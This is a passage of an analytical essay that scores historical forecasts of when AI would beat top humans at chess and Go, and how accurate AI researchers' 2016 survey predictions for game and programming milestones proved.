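| Feng-hsiung Hsu, a builder of Deep Thought | 1994 | −3 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | −2 |
| Robert Hyatt, author of the program Cray Blitz | 2000 | +3 |
| **Median of the survey** | about 2000 | about +3 |
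| **Mean of the survey, leaving out "never"** | 2005 | +8 |
| David Levy | 2014 | +17 |
| David Cahlander | never | no finite error |

The group's median error of about three years on an eight-year forecast is good, and it was on the cautious side, despite programmers' reputation for optimism. The mean is later because a few very late answers pull it up, and it would be later still if it could include the answers of "never". The respondents were also unusually well placed to judge, since Deep Thought won all five of its games at that championship. Whitley's summary doesn't separate the computer scientists from the players, so we can't tell from it which group was more accurate.

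Levy's own answer is the most surprising. Extrapolating from his graph had given 1994, but three years later he said 2014, even though Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in the meantime, which should have made 1994 look more likely. It is unclear why he departed from the graph. His judgement was off by 17 years, compared with three for the extrapolation.

These errors also depend on the outcome of one project at IBM. According to Chabris's July 1996 account, *The Last Human Champion*, IBM nearly cancelled Deep Blue more than once. If it had, the first program to win a match against a reigning champion might have been Deep Fritz, which ran on ordinary computers and beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. The survey's mean would then have been off by one year and its median by six, and Hsu's and Kaufman's answers would have looked much too early. Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue therefore doesn't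 show that the people who said 1994 or 1995 had a better understanding than those who said 2005. But whichever date is used, Levy's answer of 2014 is too late and "never" is wrong.

Deep Blue's win in one short match does not prove that it was stronger than Kasparov. It scored 3½ out of 6, equivalent to an advantage of about 58 rating points, and six games are far too few to measure a difference that small. Levy (1997) compared forecasts and extrapolations with the result and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

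### What Deep Thought's builders expected

Hsu and his colleagues explained their optimism in *Scientific American* in October 1990, when three of the four had already joined IBM. They planned a machine that would examine a billion positions per second, about 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, so a thousandfold increase in speed allows a search about 3.9 plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, that would add nearly 800 points to Deep Thought's rating of about 2600. They therefore projected a rating of 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

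The Deep Blue developers' predicted date was wrong partly because the machine was late, as in the planning fallacy. Chabris writes that the schedule was too ambitious for a team of three. Deep Blue examined about 100 million positions per second in February 1996 and about 200 million, a fifth of the planned speed, in 1997.

The team had also overestimated how much speed would improve play. At 200 points per ply, 200 million positions per second should still have given a rating of about 3200. Moravec's chart showed Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750. Regan compared the moves in the 1997 match with those of a much stronger later program, and estimated that Deep Blue played at 2850, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov at about 2585, with an even wider margin of error. The team could miss its target by hundreds of points and still win because it had aimed so far above Kasparov.

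Berliner had reached the opposite conclusion in 1990, after extensive experiments in which programs played against themselves. He and his co-authors wrote that actual gains had repeatedly fallen short of projections. They concluded that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". This is hard to reconcile with his prediction of the year before, unless he expected programmers to add the knowledge within three years too. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Thought's builders, co-wrote both Berliner's paper and the *Scientific American* article, so the disagreement was not simply between rival teams. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

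### Robert Hyatt and the isolated passed pawn

Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had developed Cray Blitz, which won the 1986 World Computer Chess Championship. At Edmonton he had predicted 2000. When Whitley asked in a March 1993 post whether he had changed his mind, Hyatt replied that the solution was further away than most people had thought and might come between 2010 and 2020. His first forecast was 3 years too late, and the revised one was 13 to 23 years too late.

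His reason was a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a queen, the strongest piece. A passed pawn is a constant threat because no enemy pawns are in a position to stop it. If it is also isolated, it has no friendly pawns beside it, so other pieces have to protect it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game, but sometimes the opponent surrounds it, the pieces defending it get stuck there, and the opponent captures it anyway.

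A strong player can usually tell which will happen. Hyatt's evaluation function could only detect the pawn and add points for it. To find out whether the pawn would survive, the program would have had to search until both sides had rearranged their pieces around it, which was too far ahead. Two weeks earlier, with a solid position in the last round of a tournament, his program had created such a pawn and scored it as an advantage. It then got so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. Hyatt also described a program that got a bonus for placing a rook on the seventh row, where rooks often attack pawns. It kept the rook there even when there were no pawns to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

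Hyatt concluded that faster search would make programs stronger than masters, and perhaps stronger than international masters, the rank below grandmaster. He thought players like Kasparov and Karpov would survive the programs' tactics and exploit their bad judgement, so programs needed better chess knowledge.

Deeper search can make up for some missing knowledge. Suppose the opponent needs four moves to surround and capture the pawn, which takes seven plies including the replies in between. A program that searches six plies ahead stops while the pawn is still on the board and counts it in its score, while a program that searches ten plies ahead finds the capture. Both can use the same crude scoring formula, but the second applies it to a position where the search has already settled whether the pawn survives.

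Nobody seems to have tested how much this helped with isolated passed pawns. The nearest evidence is a set of 24 test positions from around 1980, half of which are about strategy, especially the arrangement of pawns. Regan reports that these are still harder for modern programs than the tactical ones. In the position that the test's designers considered hardest, the program Stockfish 8 did not settle on the right move until it searched 26 plies deep, which took less than 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC. That is about twice the depth of 13 plies that Moravec's chart gives for Deep Blue.

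Deep Blue therefore probably still had the kind of weakness that Hyatt described. Kasparov exploited it in their first match, in February 1996, which he won 4–2. At the end of the last game, Deep Blue was a pawn ahead, but its pieces could hardly move. The team then had more than a year to improve Deep Blue. They planned to make it faster, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was teaching it more about chess, so its win in the 1997 rematch doesn't show that speed alone was enough.

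Hyatt had correctly identified a weakness, but he assumed that programmers would have to fix it before a program could win a match. A program that never overlooks a tactic can win despite some poor judgement about pawns. Working on the problem every day may have led him to overestimate its importance, which is a risk of the inside view. Programs' ratings already reflected the games they had lost through bad judgement, and those ratings were still rising.

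### The guesses of newsgroup readers

The other people in the discussion mostly gave a date and little reasoning. Several distinguished between winning one game and winning a match, a distinction missing from the survey question. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, before it won a match against him, so the two kinds of forecast must be checked against different dates.

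| Newsgroup reader | Single game | Match or champion-level play | Signed error for the match (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Phelps | – | early 1994 | −3 |
| Steven Edwards (a bet) | – | by the end of 1995 | −2 |
| Paul Hsieh | – | about 1996 | −1 |
| Roy Eassa | 1993 | 2003 | +6 |
| Abhay Thorat | – | 2008 | +11 |
| Don Wedding | 1996 | 2020 | +23 |
| Paul Rubin | 1996 | never | no finite error |

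The median is 2003, and five of the seven predictions were closer to the actual date than the early end of Hyatt's range. The comparison between developers and the public is unfair because the readers were chess enthusiasts who chose to reply, and at least two of them worked for computer companies. Their predictions also varied so much that some were bound to be close. Still, Hyatt's much greater knowledge of chess programs gave him no advantage in predicting the date.

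Hsieh came closest, but for the wrong reasons. He was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Thought or Deep Blue, which he thought played like machines, and he expected a commercial program such as Mephisto to win on better hardware. Rubin said "never" because he thought no champion would agree to a match once a champion had lost a game, not because of any limit on what computers could do. Thorat said a champion might agree for the money, and Kasparov earned $400,000 for winning in 1996.

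In 1985, Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, and HiTech did so about a year early. Instead of collecting, he bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion level by the end of 1995. He lost that bet by less than a year and a half.

Another reader, Richard Title, used a simple calculation to assess a suggestion that a commercial program on a new 100 MHz Pentium chip might beat Kasparov. He estimated that the chip was about four times as fast as the previous one, which wasn't enough to search even one ply deeper. At 200 points per ply, a program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best, still short of Kasparov.

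### What a champion program would need

Simon and Newell were right that the event they predicted was possible, but they got the date wrong. Other forecasters were wrong about what kind of program could win, so their error can't be measured in years.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. A program that good, he thought, would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, so it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue played chess without any such general intelligence, and by February 1996 Hofstadter had decided that chess didn't require thought after all.

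Kasparov used a similar idea to reach a different conclusion. After beating Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays. He thought that was impossible, so he concluded that no computer would beat the champion. Some early AI researchers had also assumed that great chess required broad intelligence, but this made them optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history of the field, which says they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. The same mistaken assumption could therefore make a forecaster expect too much or too little.

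Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and wrote an early paper on chess programming in 1950, was wrong about which method would work. He considered having a program examine only promising moves, as people do, or every move. He thought it would be hard to give a computer a human sense of which moves are promising, but he also expected exhaustive search to fail because he estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Chabris notes that Shannon didn't anticipate how much faster computers would become, or the shortcuts that let them skip most positions. Shannon called a speed of one million positions per second "very optimistic", and Deep Blue was about 200 times faster.

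Kasparov made a more careful argument in 1990, when the Deep Thought team told him about their planned machine. He accepted that a billion positions per second might be enough to beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He said the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's weaknesses. A match could test this claim, and at first it held up. Before the 1996 match, expert predictions ranged from a 4–2 win for Deep Blue to a 6–0 win for Kasparov. He lost the first game, adapted, and won three of the other five. Fifteen months later he lost a rematch to an improved machine.

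McCarthy's 1989 forecast was right about both the method and the date. He expected the winning program to use known techniques and probably special chess hardware, and Deep Blue used about 200 custom chips in its first match with Kasparov. McCarthy had hoped for a radically new idea instead, since programs still examined thousands or even millions of times more positions than they should need. He was sure that someone would eventually beat them all with such an idea, but his ten-year forecast assumed only existing methods.

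## Go: forecasts from 1997 to 2016

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the best programs for the board game Go still lost to ordinary amateurs. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, four games to one. Between those two matches, people predicted that such a win would come anywhere from 2015 to 2097 or later.

The developers are people who wrote programs for Go or other games, or who did AI research. The non-developers are mostly Go players and fans. The signed error is the forecast year minus 2016. A forecaster who meant beating the top-ranked player could argue for 2017, because AlphaGo didn't beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, until May of that year (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

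### Why the chess methods failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to enclose territory and captures enemy stones by surrounding them. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Four moves can therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. According to the article, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go.

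Faster computers also helped less in Go than in chess. Alpha-beta pruning, the shortcut described in the chess section, reduces the number of moves a program must examine to roughly its square root, about six for chess and 14 for Go. Doubling a computer's speed therefore lets it look about 0.39 plies further ahead in chess but only 0.26 in Go.

Even a program that searched far enough ahead could not have identified which positions were good. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a group of them is worth something only if it is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it. A single stone can determine whether a large group is alive. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a program might have to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions to determine this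 for one group. A typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and they affect each other.

### A hundred years, or until 2035

The most quoted forecast about Go comes from that 1997 article. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and added that it might take even longer. The newspaper introduced him as a fan of the game, whereas several of the other people it interviewed wrote Go programs. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of how weak the programs were in 1997, but it gave no indication of how quickly they would improve.

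The Go programmers in the article discussed methods but gave no dates. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and said a program had to play smart, like a person. A Taiwanese foundation had promised $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion by 2000, and the reporter joked in the last line that programmers hoped for an extension of another century or two.

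David Levy, who had won his chess bet against McCarthy, expected a shorter wait. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994, and from then on he said that reaching world champion level would take until about 2035. He explained why in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, shortly before the Lee match. He cited the number of moves and a problem he had not met in any other strategy game. Strong players often can't say why one move or position is better than another. They may say that one side's stones have "better shape", but they can't define this for a programmer. Levy reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from experts.

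This was a real obstacle to the programs of the time. Fotland had given his program about 1,100 patterns of stones, each with suggested moves, and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. Someone had to think of each one and code it. Levy mistakenly assumed that this would remain the only way to give a program knowledge about Go. He admitted the error in the same article, but he also remembered predicting the right year for chess, 1997, although his extrapolation had given 1994.

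### Monte Carlo tree search and its trend

The first big improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that needed hardly any knowledge of Go. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, gave the method its name and used it in Crazy Stone, the program with which he won a tournament in 2006. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains how it works. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games that start with move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those that start with move B only 54%, then A is probably better. The program also builds a tree of possible moves, and spends most of its time on branches that have been winning and some on branches it has hardly tried.

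Monte Carlo tree search avoids the problem of scoring unfinished games by playing random games to the end, when they are easy to score. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. With this method, a faster computer could play more random games and get better statistics.

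Go programs improved quickly after that, as measured by the handicaps they needed against professionals. A weaker player may start with several stones on the board, each making up for roughly one amateur rank. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo* reports that in 2008 the French program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer with a nine-stone handicap, beat an 8-dan professional, one rank below the highest. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a handicap of only four stones.

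These two games allow a rough extrapolation. Under computer-go.info's conversion, MoGo's win implies a strength of about amateur 1-kyu, just below 1-dan, and Crazy Stone's implies a strength between amateur 5-dan and 6-dan, a gain of just over five ranks in five years. At that rate, a program would have gained another three and a half ranks and equaled a 9-dan professional in 2016. But Crazy Stone still had a four-stone handicap when it beat another top professional in 2014, and extrapolating from the 2008 and 2014 games gives 2018 instead. Single games measure strength only crudely, so getting exactly 2016 is partly luck.

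Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, made a more careful forecast of this kind in 2011. According to Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee match, Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and found that programs would pass the best humans in four years. His forecast was one year too early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar trend but gave a much later date. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. That implies a gap of about ten ranks, nearly three times what the handicap games suggest. Go programs seldom played in rated human tournaments, so their trend was harder to use than the one in chess, and forecasters disagreed about how much the programs still had to improve.

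In his 2007 article, Hsu predicted a champion-level machine within ten years. He based this on brute-force search, which leading Go programmers dismissed, rather than on the trend or the new method. He proposed adding a shortcut called null-move pruning, in which the program checks whether a position would still be good if it skipped a turn, and stops searching there if so. Together with alpha-beta pruning, this would reduce the 200 moves possible each turn to an effective four or so, fewer than the six for chess. The program would still have to judge which stones were alive, and for that Hsu counted on hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much for beating the best players. A blogger replied in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* that they were obviously the most promising direction. A champion-level machine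 did arrive within Hsu's ten years, and it used Monte Carlo methods.

By 2014 progress had slowed. After Crazy Stone's second four-stone win, a reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Most Go programmers agreed that computers would eventually win without a handicap, but many Go players were not so sure. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on a rival program, also wrote in 2014 that programs would "eventually" match the grandmasters, but gave no date.

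Coulom had more experience with this method than almost anyone, and it had stopped producing gains. But Go programs had also been stuck in 2004, and a new method ended that plateau two years later. A forecaster who took the outside view might have allowed for another such breakthrough.

### How many experts expected a century

Since 2016, people have often said that experts thought a win at Go was a century away. The table lists the dated forecasts described so far and adds one from Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a form of poker. He told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take at most five years.

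| Forecaster | Occupation | Forecast made | Predicted year | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | astrophysicist and Go fan | 1997 | 2097 or later | +81 or more |
| David Levy | chess master and writer on game programs | after 1994 | about 2035 | about +19 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | designer of Deep Blue | 2007 | by 2017 | at most +1 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 | −1 |
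| Rémi Coulom | Go programmer | 2014 | about 2024 | about +8 |
| Nick Bostrom | philosopher | 2014 | about 2024 | about +8 |
| Michael Bowling | poker-program researcher | 2015 | by 2020 | at most +4 |

Only Hut expected the win to take a century. All four forecasts that game programmers made after 2006 put it within ten years. The table is not a fair sample of expert opinion, since it contains only forecasts that somebody repeated or wrote down, but Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about Go before AlphaGo. A 2016 survey of AI researchers included a question about Go, but the survey took place after the match and the question was about a harder task.

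Relative to the actual wait, however, Hut's forecast was about as wrong as Coulom's. Hut predicted at least 100 years for something that was less than 19 years away, so he was off by a factor of more than five. Coulom predicted ten years for something that was less than two years away, which is about the same factor. Coulom's error in years is much smaller mainly because he made his forecast much later.

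In 2016, people described earlier expectations that were closer to Coulom's forecast than to Hut's. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said many researchers had expected the win to take another five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game*. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* gave the figure as at least another ten. Discover later wrote that for AI experts "even 2030 would be a stretch". The reporter who had interviewed Hut in 1997 went further in *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army*, describing the hundred-year view as the prevailing wisdom of its time. That may be true, but his 1997 article quotes nobody else who gave a date.

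### How AlphaGo combined learning with search

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, the kind of program Flickr used to detect birds in photos. DeepMind built AlphaGo in three steps.

The team first trained a policy network on a large collection of games from an online Go server to predict strong players' moves. It then had the program play against itself and used the positions and results of those games to train a value network, which estimates each side's chance of winning from the position alone. Finally, the team built both networks into the search. The policy network narrows the 200 possible moves to a few worth examining, and the search evaluates the resulting positions using both the value network and simulated games played to the end.

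The two networks dealt with the two problems that had made Go hard, the number of moves and the lack of a scoring formula. They also removed the obstacle behind Levy's forecast, because nobody had to explain good shape to a network that could learn it from strong players' moves.

A 2012 book by researchers in the field said that reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results) could "hardly be employed well" for Go, because a program could not learn to judge positions accurately enough. The same passage, in a chapter on future research, called for new methods that could learn to do this in complex games and still run fast. The value network was such a method. The book described the missing piece well, but it is not a forecast because it did not predict when anyone would find one.

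Levy and Coulom could hardly have accounted for neural networks in their forecasts, because nobody had yet shown that such networks could play Go well. The first strong evidence came in December 2014, seven months after Coulom's forecast, when a network built by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A headline in *MIT Technology Review* that month suggested that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players, which gave its readers more than a year to revise their forecasts.

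Part of Coulom's error was that his experience of writing Go programs also gave him no way to predict how much money and staff Google would commit. Brundage points out that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while most Go programs had one or two authors. The largest version in DeepMind's tests used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks fastest. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. However, at a gathering of game AI experts about a year before, those present generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

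### Before the match with Lee

On 27 January 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* that the program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a closed match the previous October. It was due to play Lee in March. Fotland, who had dismissed brute force in 1997, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

The forecasting site Metaculus had opened a question in December on whether a program would beat a professional in 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% before the Fan news to 90% after it. The 30% was too low, but it was much higher than someone who thought a win was decades away would have given.

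Most Go players still expected Lee to win, and Lee predicted a score of 5–0 or 4–1 in his favour. Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, and several professionals who had studied the October games thought AlphaGo was not yet at Lee's level. Myungwan Kim, a professional who recorded a commentary on those games, said the program had trouble timing its moves and judging how the value of stones changed during a game. He also thought that it would stop improving if it played mostly against itself, and that it needed games against 9-dan professionals.

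In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on a Go players' forum, the strong British amateur Uberdude asked members to predict the score. Of 113 votes, 80 were for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". The most popular answer was 4–1 to Lee, with 35 votes. The count for AlphaGo is probably too high, because some people seem to have voted after they knew the result. After the match, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had picked the correct score, but the poll now shows 12 votes for it.

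Forecasting sites did better. On the day before the first game, the forecast for AlphaGo was 65% on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which attracted 571 forecasters. It had been fairly steady since early February. Metaculus stood at 64%. Good Judgment Open's final figure of 98% dates from after AlphaGo had won the first two games. A 65% forecast has a Brier score of 0.12 if the event happens.

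One of the most confident forecasters on Good Judgment Open was a superforecaster, someone selected for an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. He gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of beating Lee, for a Brier score of 0.90. He thought Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, but Fan had won two of five informal games against AlphaGo, played with less time per move. He also found Kim's commentary convincing, and noted that chess programs took nine years to go from beating an international master to beating Kasparov.

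His 5% was a sensible estimate for the version of AlphaGo that played Fan in October. A member of Uberdude's forum had looked up a rating site that gave Fan a 3% chance of beating Lee in a single game. Another calculated that if AlphaGo had an even chance of beating Fan five times in a row, it must win about 87% of single games against him. By the rating formula in the chess section, these figures put Lee about 600 points above Fan, and AlphaGo about 330 points above Fan. AlphaGo would then have a 17% chance of winning each game against Lee, and about a 4% chance of winning at least three out of five.

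But Lee was going to play the March version, which nobody outside DeepMind could examine. The program had trained for five more months, and DeepMind had hired Fan to help improve it. A forum member also reported supplying DeepMind with a collection of professional games in December. Many voters knew that the main uncertainty was how much the program had improved since October. Uberdude observed that it had seemed to be about amateur 3-dan in February 2015 and at least 8-dan by October, a gain of five ranks in eight months. He assumed that progress would slow, and expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1.

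Brundage based his forecast on a trend in AlphaGo's ratings rather than on its games. DeepMind had published ratings for versions running on different numbers of processors, all with two seconds per move. He extended the trend to roughly five minutes per move, which was closer to match conditions, and got a rating of about 3,500, Lee's level. Because the team was also improving the program, he concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. He warned that the trend might flatten at higher levels, as it had for Deep Blue.

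A commenter on Good Judgment Open reached a similar view without knowing the program's rating. The commenter argued that DeepMind would hardly have chosen the date or offered a $1 million prize if it thought its chances of winning were 5%. The superforecaster replied that he did not want to read too much into the team's actions. But DeepMind could test the new version against the October one every day, so its willingness to play in March was some of the best evidence available to outsiders.

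After Lee lost the first two games, opinion shifted toward AlphaGo. On Metaculus, 73 forecasters answered *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and together gave him a 25% chance. If the games were independent, that implied AlphaGo had about a 91% chance of winning each one. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March, when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

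## AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for games and programming

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers' forecasts about AI as a whole. The survey began seven weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016.

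The developers in this survey were machine-learning researchers, most of them at universities. The survey included no non-developers, so it can show how accurate the researchers were but not whether non-developers would have done worse.

### How the survey defined a milestone

The survey covered 32 tasks, called milestones. Each respondent predicted when AI would be able to do four of them, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each task. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

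Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The table gives this combined forecast for eight game and programming tasks. It also gives each half's median answers, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

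| Task | Combined forecast | Year given for a 50% chance | Chance given for mid-2026 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 90% | not shown |
| Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 70% | met in 2019 |
| StarCraft 2 | 2022 | 2021 | 70% | not shown |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 2021 | 40% | not shown |
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 50% | met in 2021 |
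| All Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 50% | probably met in 2020 |
| A random new computer game | 2028 | 2026 | 25% | no direct test |
| Go, with a human amount of practice | 2034 | 2024 | 10% | not shown |

The full wording of the questions is often stricter than these labels. The StarCraft program had to beat the best players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, so the Go question was about a program that could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The survey included estimates that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself.

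The survey's poker milestone was a program that played "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker, and AI reached it almost exactly when forecast. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals, including a past winner of the World Series main event, at six-player Texas hold'em. Poker players who commented on a 2020 post by Grace pointed out that the real event mostly uses tables of nine or ten people, and that a winner also has to exploit weak opponents, which the programs didn't try to do.

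AI met the Python code milestone about three years before the combined forecast (a signed error of about +3 years). The program had to write readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, from only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Later results in programming contests are hard to explain as recall, an objection a sceptic could have raised in 2021 because a model trained on public code has seen quicksort many times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports a 2026 win against human programmers, and adds that an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university contest.

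### Six early, six late

The best-known check of these forecasts is Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. He compared the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance with the year when, in his judgement, AI reached it. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling" and found six forecasts too early and six too late, so the researchers had no overall bias. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range they had given.

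The even split depends on generous counting. By Alexander's own dates, AI learned to group unfamiliar images, sort long lists of numbers and answer simple factual questions six months to a year later than forecast. His total of six late arrivals is right only if those three count as on time; a strict count gives nine. Two of the six early arrivals are also doubtful. His first table lists transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a video as achieved by 2022, but the article's later tables list both as not yet achieved.

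The timing of the check, June 2023, also favoured early arrivals. Respondents had expected all six of the early tasks to arrive in 2026, and no task expected that year could yet be counted as late.

Having only one task miss the range is also less impressive than it sounds. The range runs from the year by which a task was given a 10% chance of being achieved to the year by which it was given a 90% chance. It should therefore contain the true date 80% of the time, not 90% as Alexander says. By June 2023 only three of the 32 tasks (poker, grouping images and Angry Birds) had passed their 90% year, and one of those had not been achieved. The other 29 could not yet have missed the range by being late.

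### One Atari milestone, clause by clause

Alexander scored the main Atari task as unmet. The survey described the task as having AI "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. Grace (2020) examined in *Atari early* whether this result met the survey's description.

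She found that the human baseline came from professional game testers for at least 49 of the 57 games, and that the baselines for the other games seemed to meet a similar standard. She also concluded that, on a reasonable reading, the program did not use knowledge about particular games.

"All Atari games" was harder to settle because there are hundreds of them, though respondents may have had only the benchmark in mind. Even if "all" is taken literally, the benchmark's designers had drawn 50 of its games at random from 123 suitable ones, so a program that could play all 50 could probably learn the others. The task also only had to be "feasible", so DeepMind did not need to have played every game by 2020, as long as a leading laboratory could have done so within another year. *Atari early* concludes that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

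Alexander labels the same task "Beat the best human Atari players", which is harder than beating professional testers. He also describes the laundry task as folding as well as the best humans, but the survey asked only about folding as well as the median clothing-store employee.

If Grace is right, the Atari forecast was about five years too late, and AI met the task before 2021, the year by which the median respondent gave it only a 10% chance. This would be the second miss outside the researchers' range. The Angry Birds forecast missed in the opposite direction, because the task was still unmet after the date by which the median respondent gave it a 90% chance.

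### A second scoring

Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, published three months before Alexander's article. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the researchers had expected about nine. The two checks were not fully independent, since Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's paper.

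Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19, then changed it to 0.21 after revising his verdicts on StarCraft and on a task about explaining a game program's moves. When he made every forecast timeline half as long again, the score rose to 0.26, and when he shortened them all by a similar factor, it rose to 0.29. Lower scores are better, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

The researchers did less well at distinguishing which tasks would happen. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, the same as the researchers. Nobody could have known that number in 2016, and Levermore rounded the forecasts in a way that probably made them look worse. For example, he treated a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten as having a 10% chance. When he shuffled the forecasts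 randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

Alexander's readers disputed Levermore's verdict that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high grades. One reader thought ChatGPT could already do it, so he had it write about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the essay 5 out of 9. He later said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met the standard. Alexander counted the task as met in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted.

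Levermore also counted only what laboratories had publicly done, although the survey asked what they could do. Anything a laboratory could have built but didn't therefore counts against the forecast, which matters a great deal for games.

### Angry Birds and the games nobody tried

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks to destroy the pigs hiding in them. The survey asked when AI would play new levels better than the best human players. The combined forecast was three years, the shortest for any of the 32 tasks. More than seven years after that date, no public result appears to show a program doing this.

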